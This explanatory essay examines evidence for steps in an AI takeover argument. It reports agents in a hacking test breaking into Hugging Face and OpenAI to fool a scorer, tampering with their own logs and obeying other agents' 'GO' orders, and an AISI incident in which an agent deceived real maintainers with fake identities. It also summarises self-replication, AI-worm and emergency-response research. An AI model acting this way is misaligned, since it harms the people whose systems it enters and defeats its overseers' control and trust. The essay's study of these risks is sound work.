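The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They downloaded four private collections of the company's code and some private datasets, and they obtained credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, but it never took effect. A successful change could have affected the many people who build on what Hugging Face distributes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the site, and says the company checked its own published software and found it clean.

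The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but could not identify it. The other agents continued until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. Some noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

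### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts through security alerts. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone carrying one out. So the company switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were.

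OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. By then agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. Agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software service. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July the two companies discovered that they had found some of the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It blocked ExploitGym, locked away the research model's weights and reported by 23 July that it had shut down every agent using that family of models. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down.

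Hugging Face therefore removed the agents about two days after the first serious breach, while OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible. OpenAI was better placed to detect the attack, since it could have read the agents' reasoning as they produced it. It already used AI monitors to do this for many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not for these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had first improved those monitors using what it knew about the incident, so they might do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

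The incident is stronger evidence of ability than Zero Energy in one respect, because Hugging Face is a working company that was trying to keep intruders out. The agents did have advantages that a lone intruder would lack: very large computing budgets, hundreds of collaborators and credentials that other people had carelessly exposed. Even so, the evidence for step 1 no longer comes only from simulated networks and laboratory targets.

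### What the agents were after

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI to study how the agents behaved and why. Before the attack on Hugging Face began, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. They did this within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators. Until the investigation, most people writing about the attack had mistakenly assumed that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. Platformer admits to having made this mistake in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

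The agents kept working after they had the flag. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would fail them if they had not used the intended vulnerability. For many of them, using it was impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended vulnerability, an unintended fault in the test. The agents therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and many hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked.

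The investigators had AI models sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
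| A request from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. The investigators found the two motives hard to separate and did not have time to check the sorting in detail. Agents often attacked in search of something useful, without clearly identifying how the attack would help.

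OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which did not have the check that worried the agents. It accepted a correct flag however an agent had found it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI says they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, with limited success. They were almost always trying to deceive the scorer rather than people.

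OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, since most agents in the sample had both motives. But the investigators' account better explains why many agents kept attacking for days when they already had the right answer, which OpenAI acknowledges happened.

Many agents recognised that the attack was not part of their task. One wrote that exploiting outside systems was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part. Another agent refused on ethical grounds to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and achieved the first breach vetoed the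 request as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that had asked obeyed.

These scruples rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried. Some agents thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others reported problems on the message board instead.

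### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour, and traces much of it to training.

- **Reward hacking.** In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model.
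- **Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks.** The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and this group accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.
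- **Unauthorised communication.** OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. It believes that they generalised from this and learned to improvise channels of their own when they did not have the tool. The more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during training.
- **Goals taken over from other agents.** One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

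The last of these patterns sometimes lowered an agent's chance of passing the test. Coordinating agents asked others with little computing budget left to run experiments that might reveal something about the scorer but could ruin those agents' own attempts. Several agreed. One reasoned that sacrificing its attempt was rational because it was unlikely to pass anyway. The investigators believe the group achieved things that no agent could have achieved alone, even with a very large budget.

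However, the agents coordinated poorly. They ignored requests to pause, overwrote each other's work and once triggered an unwanted action by posting under another agent's name. They also confidently predicted events that never happened.

Most of the evidence for these causes comes from OpenAI's own review of its training records, which the outside investigation did not cover. Harmful habits increased during training, so training is a plausible cause, but an increase over one run does not prove that training led to the attack. The test conditions also mattered. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround its public models, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments.

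This last result is encouraging for ordinary users, and OpenAI has reason to stress it. It is less reassuring about the risk of takeover, because a model that behaves well under one set of instructions and attacks a company under another is not reliably aligned.

### The limits of the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Almost everything they examined dated from 7 to 13 July. They agreed seven questions with the company in advance. Their scope did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

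OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

They needed the models because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although the same model had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case the model described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

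Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent, since OpenAI decided which dates it covered and might not invite the investigators back if it disliked the result. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and editing decisions. Platformer points to the week after 13 July, when agents gained control of an OpenAI cluster. The outside investigators did not study that week, and OpenAI has published little about it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

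These limits only slightly weaken the main findings about motive. The transcripts contain many direct statements of what the agents wanted, and OpenAI gained nothing by letting outsiders describe a cover-up that involved hundreds of its agents. The findings about what the agents did not do are less certain. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, but they relied on searches by an AI model that might have missed or excused the worst cases.

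### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI discovered an incident of its own. It had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The developers' filters were off, and AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test. They occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

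Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for using its accounts, which later agents found and used. One agent running Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

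In the most serious case, that agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source program used by the public. It researched the program's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent harmful files and misleading messages to real people. AISI had never seen an agent aim social engineering at real people before. The Hugging Face attack was far larger, but an agent in that attack had objected even to sending a stranger a polite email.

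People stopped the worst attempts. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the behaviour had been going on for three days. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

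AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they did not escape from their sandbox, and they did not attack AISI's own systems. AISI had also not told them to avoid social engineering, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction.

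As with ExploitGym, some of the tasks looked impossible. Mistakes in the instructions led agents to believe they could not succeed without going beyond the test. But in some runs the agent went beyond the test even when it had everything it needed for the intended solution, so seemingly impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. If an agent thinks a maintainer is a character in an exercise, deceiving the maintainer does not show that it is willing to deceive real people, but its malicious code would do the same damage.

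The problem extends beyond one company's models. AISI says Anthropic has also reported recent incidents. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no laboratory has a robust solution and argued that companies should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them. Platformer, which quotes him, adds that every model in a separate AISI study of hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time.

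### Break-ins without a plan to rule

These agents broke into real systems without anyone ordering them to, whether or not "rogue" is the right word for them. Neither investigation found an agent trying to gain power over people. As far as anyone can tell from their reasoning, they were trying to complete a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

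The agents came closest to power-seeking when they sought access because it might be useful. Two-thirds of the sampled attackers wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were instead gathering information and access that might help the group. On a small scale, this is what the usual argument for step 4 predicts, because the agents valued access as a means to something else. But they sought it over a few days to get a test score, and no published evidence suggests that they would have kept gathering it after they passed.

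That modest aim still led hundreds of agents to take over parts of a company that had nothing to do with their test, often while recognising that they should not. An AI takeover would need much more, although Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the incident went more than halfway there. The incidents are also weak evidence about ordinary use, since in both cases the testers had asked the agents to hack, removed safeguards and set some tasks that were, or appeared, impossible.

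The largest gap in the public evidence is the week from 13 to 19 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argues that the published facts do not rule out that agents set up a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI or copied their own weights to computers elsewhere. He doubts they did either, because he would expect the consequences to be obvious by now.

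## Whether an AI could spread and survive a human response

Step 2 is the claim that an AI could stay in computer systems while people tried to remove it. The AI would have to set up working copies of a model on other machines, and enough of those copies would have to outlast the search for them. Researchers have learned a good deal since 2025 about whether an AI could make the copies, but they know much less about whether enough of them would survive.

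### From separate skills to complete copies

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, provides an early baseline. AISI reasoned that an AI replicating in the wild would need to obtain a model's weights, get the model running on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access over time. It divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks and tested seven leading models on them. In 15 of the families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds at a task only 7 per cent of the time meets this threshold. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the same model met it in nine families.

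AISI tested the models' replication skills one at a time. The models were good at renting computing power through a provider's website, but they struggled to set up copies that would keep running and failed completely at the kind of identity check banks use. A model that lacks one of these skills probably cannot replicate, but having them all might not be enough, because the model would also have to combine them.

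A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested hacking and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. Each agent had to break into a second computer and install a model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | What it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
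|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 27% |

The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in the nine months between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring what an AI could do if it chose to, but it makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time and succeeded in only 12 of its 82 runs.

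The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model that the researchers gave them, rather than copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' computers. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well a strong model can set up a weaker one. The Qwen models copied themselves. In one run, the smaller of the two in the table spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy launched the next without human help, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

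Most attempts to produce a chain of copies failed. The larger Qwen model succeeded 19 per cent of the time with the first copy, 9 per cent with the second and 6 per cent with the third. With one try at each, it would make all three copies about once in a thousand attempts, though an agent that could retry would do better.

### Objections to the replication tests

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* includes several reservations from outside experts. The researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately weak targets. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, saw the hacks as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself).

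The experts also doubted that such copying would go unnoticed. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. This objection depends on how good the monitoring is, but it is stronger for the most capable models, which are probably much larger.

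Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each of their targets had a single, easy vulnerability and none of the defensive layers that a real system would have. The agents also knew which machine to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model. They did not test whether the agents could find such machines.

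*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, on a larger network. The researchers built a worm directed by an open-weight model small enough to run on a single AI accelerator chip. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, all set up with common weaknesses. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it spread to an average of 20 machines, or 62 per cent. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, so the experiment measured how far it spread but not whether it could survive.

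Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more sceptical. They reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could contribute to a loss of control, and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they had on it gave conflicting results. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it predates every model that did well in the Palisade tests. Its criticism of test conditions is less dated. The reviewers rated none of the 19 studies highly for how closely it matched real conditions. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. For example, testing whether people could get rid of a self-replicating AI would mean releasing one onto the internet.

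### What a copy needs to run on

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the hardware that runs them. The memory they need is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one.

- A model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 54 GB. It fits on one large accelerator, such as the 80 GB ones in the Palisade tests.
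- A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB. It would fill at least thirteen such accelerators before allowing for the extra memory a model uses while working.

Thirteen accelerators that have to work together make a cluster, and somebody owns it, pays for it and can switch it off. Air and colleagues put the rent for two high-end accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour, so thirteen would cost roughly $23,000 to $37,000 a month. A rogue deployment could run many agents on one cluster, but they would all stop if the cluster did. The several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's illustration would also stop if their hardware did. They would run on the hardware that trained the model, and the developer knows where that is.

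Watkins therefore thinks it is not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. But in an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be only months from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

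Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and stronger models could do the whole job in simplified tests. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), these tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

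Such copies would have no central point that people could shut off. They might also spread slowly. If their number doubled every three days, for example, one copy would become about a thousand in a month if nobody removed any. But a thousand small models are a very different threat from one model that can get past the defenses of a hardened company network. At present, stronger AIs are harder to move between computers, and a takeover would seem to need both strength and mobility.

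An AI that stays on its developer's computers does not face this trade-off, because the cluster it needs is already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, have appeared since.

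### The narrowing gap between open-weight and closed models

The trade-off between strength and mobility also weakens as models anyone can download improve. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

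To copy a closed model, an AI would first have to take the weights from the developer, and in *RepliBench* the models struggled against realistic defences around weights. This obstacle does not exist for open-weight models, which would also be harder to remove. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its research model in July. After an open-weight release, copies remain on private computers all over the world, so even if people deleted every rogue copy, the model could be started again.

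AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the strongest closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The 7-month estimate comes from a small set of cyber ranges. AISI considers these weaker evidence than its short tasks, which showed a gap of 4 to 5 months. AISI also cannot say whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

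A downloadable model still needs hardware, and the leading ones are too big for a single accelerator. The Palisade results suggest that this protection is weakening too. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one accelerator, matched GPT-5.4's 33 per cent success rate, at least against easy targets. The comparison favours Qwen, which had a much smaller set of weights to copy, but leading closed models had success rates close to zero a year earlier.

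### Removing copies faster than they appear

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about AI agents that could sustain themselves, states that persistence becomes practical when an agent makes new copies faster than people take them down. A modest difference in the removal rate can decide whether the population grows or shrinks. If copying adds 25 per cent to the population each day and people remove 20 per cent, it grows by about 5 per cent a day and doubles every two weeks. If people remove 30 per cent instead, it shrinks by 5 per cent a day, but a thousand copies still take about four and a half months to dwindle to one.

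Neither rate would stay constant in practice. A copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. In July 2026, Hugging Face shut the agents out after about two days. If copies doubled every hour, they would outnumber the people on Earth after 33 hours. They would run out of suitable machines long before that, so the supply of hardware matters more than the speed of copying.

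Repairs also slow the spread. The worm WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so anyone who repaired them was safe. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm directed by an AI model can choose a different attack for each machine, so repairing one flaw closes only one way in. Repair then becomes slower and more expensive, but it still helps. About 38 per cent of the machines in their experiment remained free of the worm after a week, even though the researchers had made all of them vulnerable.

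People also have an advantage because computers are physical objects that stand in buildings, draw power and belong to someone. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed measures that governments could use to stop dangerous AI work and graded how ready the technology is. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres, or restricting what runs in them. There are not yet even working prototypes of chips that report their own location, or of good ways to monitor consumer computers.

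Their grades are consistent with the hardware calculations. The machines that the strongest models need are easier for people to find and switch off than the machines that small models can use. But the grades cover only technology, and a measure that is technically ready may have no law or agreement to support it. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to start soon, because every year of delay makes tracking harder.

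Defenders can also use AI. Against copies of an open-weight model, they should have models that are 4 to 7 months ahead, which is the lead that AISI measured. In July, safeguards on commercial models prevented Hugging Face from using that lead. Against a rogue copy of the strongest model, defenders would have no lead. They might have to rely on other copies of the same model, and would need reason to believe that those copies were on their side. A good defence could therefore depend on the model being reliably aligned, when the rogue copy had already shown that it was not.

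### Plans for an emergency

Most work on AI safety tries to prevent a loss of control, and planning for what to do afterwards is recent. RAND, an American policy research institute, published one of the first frameworks. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) emphasise that organisations need to prepare and coordinate before an incident.

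RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential* illustrates one reason for this. Participants played the American president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had no known motive and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Participants saw correct attribution as essential to the international response. A government that wrongly blamed another country might retaliate against it while the agents kept spreading. Hugging Face faced a small version of this attribution problem in July.

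Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a more detailed plan for catastrophic incidents. The first stage is containment, which stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The second is removing the threat, and the last is recovery. Gruetzemacher insists on removing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions, because otherwise the situation returns to where it began.

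He distinguishes an AI that deliberately works against people from accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. A hostile AI calls for deliberate escalation through three levels:

- Level 0 consists of closer monitoring, the isolation of particular systems and the use of AI against the intruder.
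- Level 1 adds the shutdown of networks and the denial of computing hardware, with countries acting together.
- Level 2 extends to power supplies and factories, and accepts catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

People depend on the same infrastructure, so officials who expect a power cut to kill many of their own citizens will hesitate to order one, and the AI could spread further in the meantime. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing supplies of food, medicine and electricity for such a shutdown would make officials more willing to act in time. His framework has no response plan for cases in which regaining control is impossible, and relies instead on hardening systems in advance.

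### Measures of last resort

If an AI had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe, local measures might be too late. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most drastic response is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulse would destroy, since ordinary buildings provide some shielding and a windowless, metal-clad building can cut the field to a tenth of its strength. Damage to power grids could hurt people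 more than it hurt the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate with their own nuclear weapons.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still enormously harmful, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment rely on it. It would also be very hard. The internet has no central switch, and its traffic passes through more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links, most of them outside the United States. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole network in any useful time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, without the internet to organise the work.

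His third option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than his other options, and it would do less damage. The tools would have an important advantage because their owners could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could get. But nobody has built such tools, and one independent enough to win might itself be hard to control.

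Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not offer an effective solution, so preventing such a crisis is imperative. His analysis is the best support for step 2, but it assumes an AI that has already spread worldwide or soon will. He suggests that an AI this threatening might also survive without human maintenance, which no current system could do. He leaves out local measures, although he expects them to be critical to any overall strategy. While the AI can run in only one data centre, cutting the power there is enough to stop it and carries no risk of nuclear war.

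## Whether control of computers would become control of society

Step 3 is the claim that an AI in control of enough computers could control society. Researchers cannot test this on a cyber range, and there is less public evidence for it than for steps 1 and 2. In May 2026, AI developers, academics and government officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report that followed in July. The contributors judged that the evidence on loss of control concerns component abilities, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, which they regard as early warnings.

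Their report predates the Zero Energy results and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In both cases agents combined many abilities over hours or days, so the evidence is no longer only of separate abilities. But these abilities all belong to steps 1 and 2. The agents broke into systems and kept their access for a while, and no human had to obey them.

The written arguments have a similar gap. Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that writers on AI safety show that a catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how an AI with bad aims would cause large-scale damage. The chess analogy does not fill this gap, because step 3 first requires a definition of winning.

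### Access, command, disruption and lasting power

"Control of computers" can mean several things, which the example of a city's water company helps to separate.

- Access is the ability to get into a computer and use what is on it. An intruder with access to the company's office network might read its email.
- Command is the ability to decide what the machines do. An intruder has it if the pumps start and stop on its instructions.
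- Disruption is the ability to stop something that people rely on, such as the water supply.
- Lasting power means that the city's people keep doing what the intruder wants and cannot get rid of it.

An AI that gets into a computer network often doesn't gain control of all of it. When Claude Mythos Preview first attempted the Cooling Tower range, it got into the office part of the network but never reached the industrial equipment. The Hugging Face agents ran code on dozens of servers but took full control of only one, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours.

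Someone who controls one of a city's water pumps may still be unable to cut off the water, because the city has other pumps, full reservoirs and staff who can open valves by hand. But an intruder can cause disruption without controlling anything, since wrecking a system takes less understanding than running it.

The widest gap is between disruption and lasting power. Cutting off a city's water does not by itself make people follow orders. An intruder could make threats, as criminals do when they lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. But a threat works only on people who believe that giving in will end the harm and that repairing the damage would be worse for them. Making a threat also alerts people to the intruder, so they start looking for it. A criminal gang can accept these limits because it needs to be paid only once. To govern a city, an AI would have to keep its threats credible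 for years while the people it threatened worked to remove them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reliably achieve them. Wanting the sun to rise, for example, is not control, because it would rise regardless. Whoever is in control must sense what is happening, decide what to do, and intervene, then repeat these steps because the world has changed in the meantime.

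They add two conditions that bear on a takeover. First, a controller needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs its plans, as the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby argued. Second, everyone who carries out the work must have goals that fit those of whoever is in charge. Even if a delivery company plans its routes perfectly, the parcels arrive only if the drivers intend to deliver them.

By this standard, an AI that can shut down a city's water can intervene, but it does not yet control the city. To control it, the AI would have to find out what people were doing, including what they arranged face to face, and respond to everything they tried. It would also need many of them to carry out its decisions. Disruption could make control harder, because a power cut would disable the cameras and telephones the AI used to observe them.

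Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamped the courts, for example, judges would be less able to reach sound verdicts, but no AI would be running the courts. They treat control as a matter of degree that depends on who holds it and over what. A government might lose control of its ports while keeping its army, police and tax offices. An AI could therefore do enormous and even permanent damage without taking over.

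### When shared software fails

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did great damage but gave the attackers no authority over Ukraine, where it began, or over the shipping company Maersk, one of its victims. Hackers had hidden software that made computers unusable in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed Russia's armed forces, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Its chairman later said that the company had moved about 80 per cent of its usual volume in the meantime because staff did the work by hand.

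In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but repairs took far longer because staff had to restart many of the machines in person, one at a time.

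These cases support the worry that one fault in shared software can cause failures in many places at once. They also show that such failures do not automatically transfer power, since every organisation's managers were still in charge when the computers were working again.

The CrowdStrike and NotPetya failures have a serious weakness as evidence about an AI, because neither involved an opponent that watched the recovery and acted against it. CrowdStrike's update was an accident, and NotPetya's makers did not use the confusion to govern anyone. The cases show that widespread disruption is not itself a takeover, but we can learn much less from them about what a capable opponent could do with it.

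### Numbers, money and human helpers

Karnofsky's account relies on the size of the AI population. His illustration starts with several hundred million copies, but the number could grow, because AIs that can do skilled work can also earn money and rent more hardware. They could also find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Karnofsky thinks they might build a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one, as he writes in his Cold Takes essay.

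In Karnofsky's main version, it is mostly people who spread AI through the economy, because doing so is profitable. The AI systems, which he assumes are hostile and able to coordinate, need a place to operate where people cannot switch them off. They could get one through human allies, whom they might win over by deception, threats or sincere promises. The allies would own the property on paper. From there the AIs could gather money, equipment and more supporters until they could overpower everyone else. Karnofsky leaves open which of these methods would matter most.

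In this account, AIs would gain lasting power without a period of widespread disruption, by acquiring resources and people as companies and states do. This route depends less on hacking and more on what society lets an AI own, earn and decide.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputes this step of the argument. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His advantage comes from the knowledge, tools and trading partners that his society gives him. Someone twice as clever as Bob gets a somewhat larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good.

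She draws the same lesson from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, it took about a hundred thousand people several years. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person is therefore unlikely to match what a whole society can do. It would also need money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for trustworthiness, all of which people can withhold. An AI that works for a company does not normally receive wages. Its owners keep the proceeds, so being useful need not make it more powerful.

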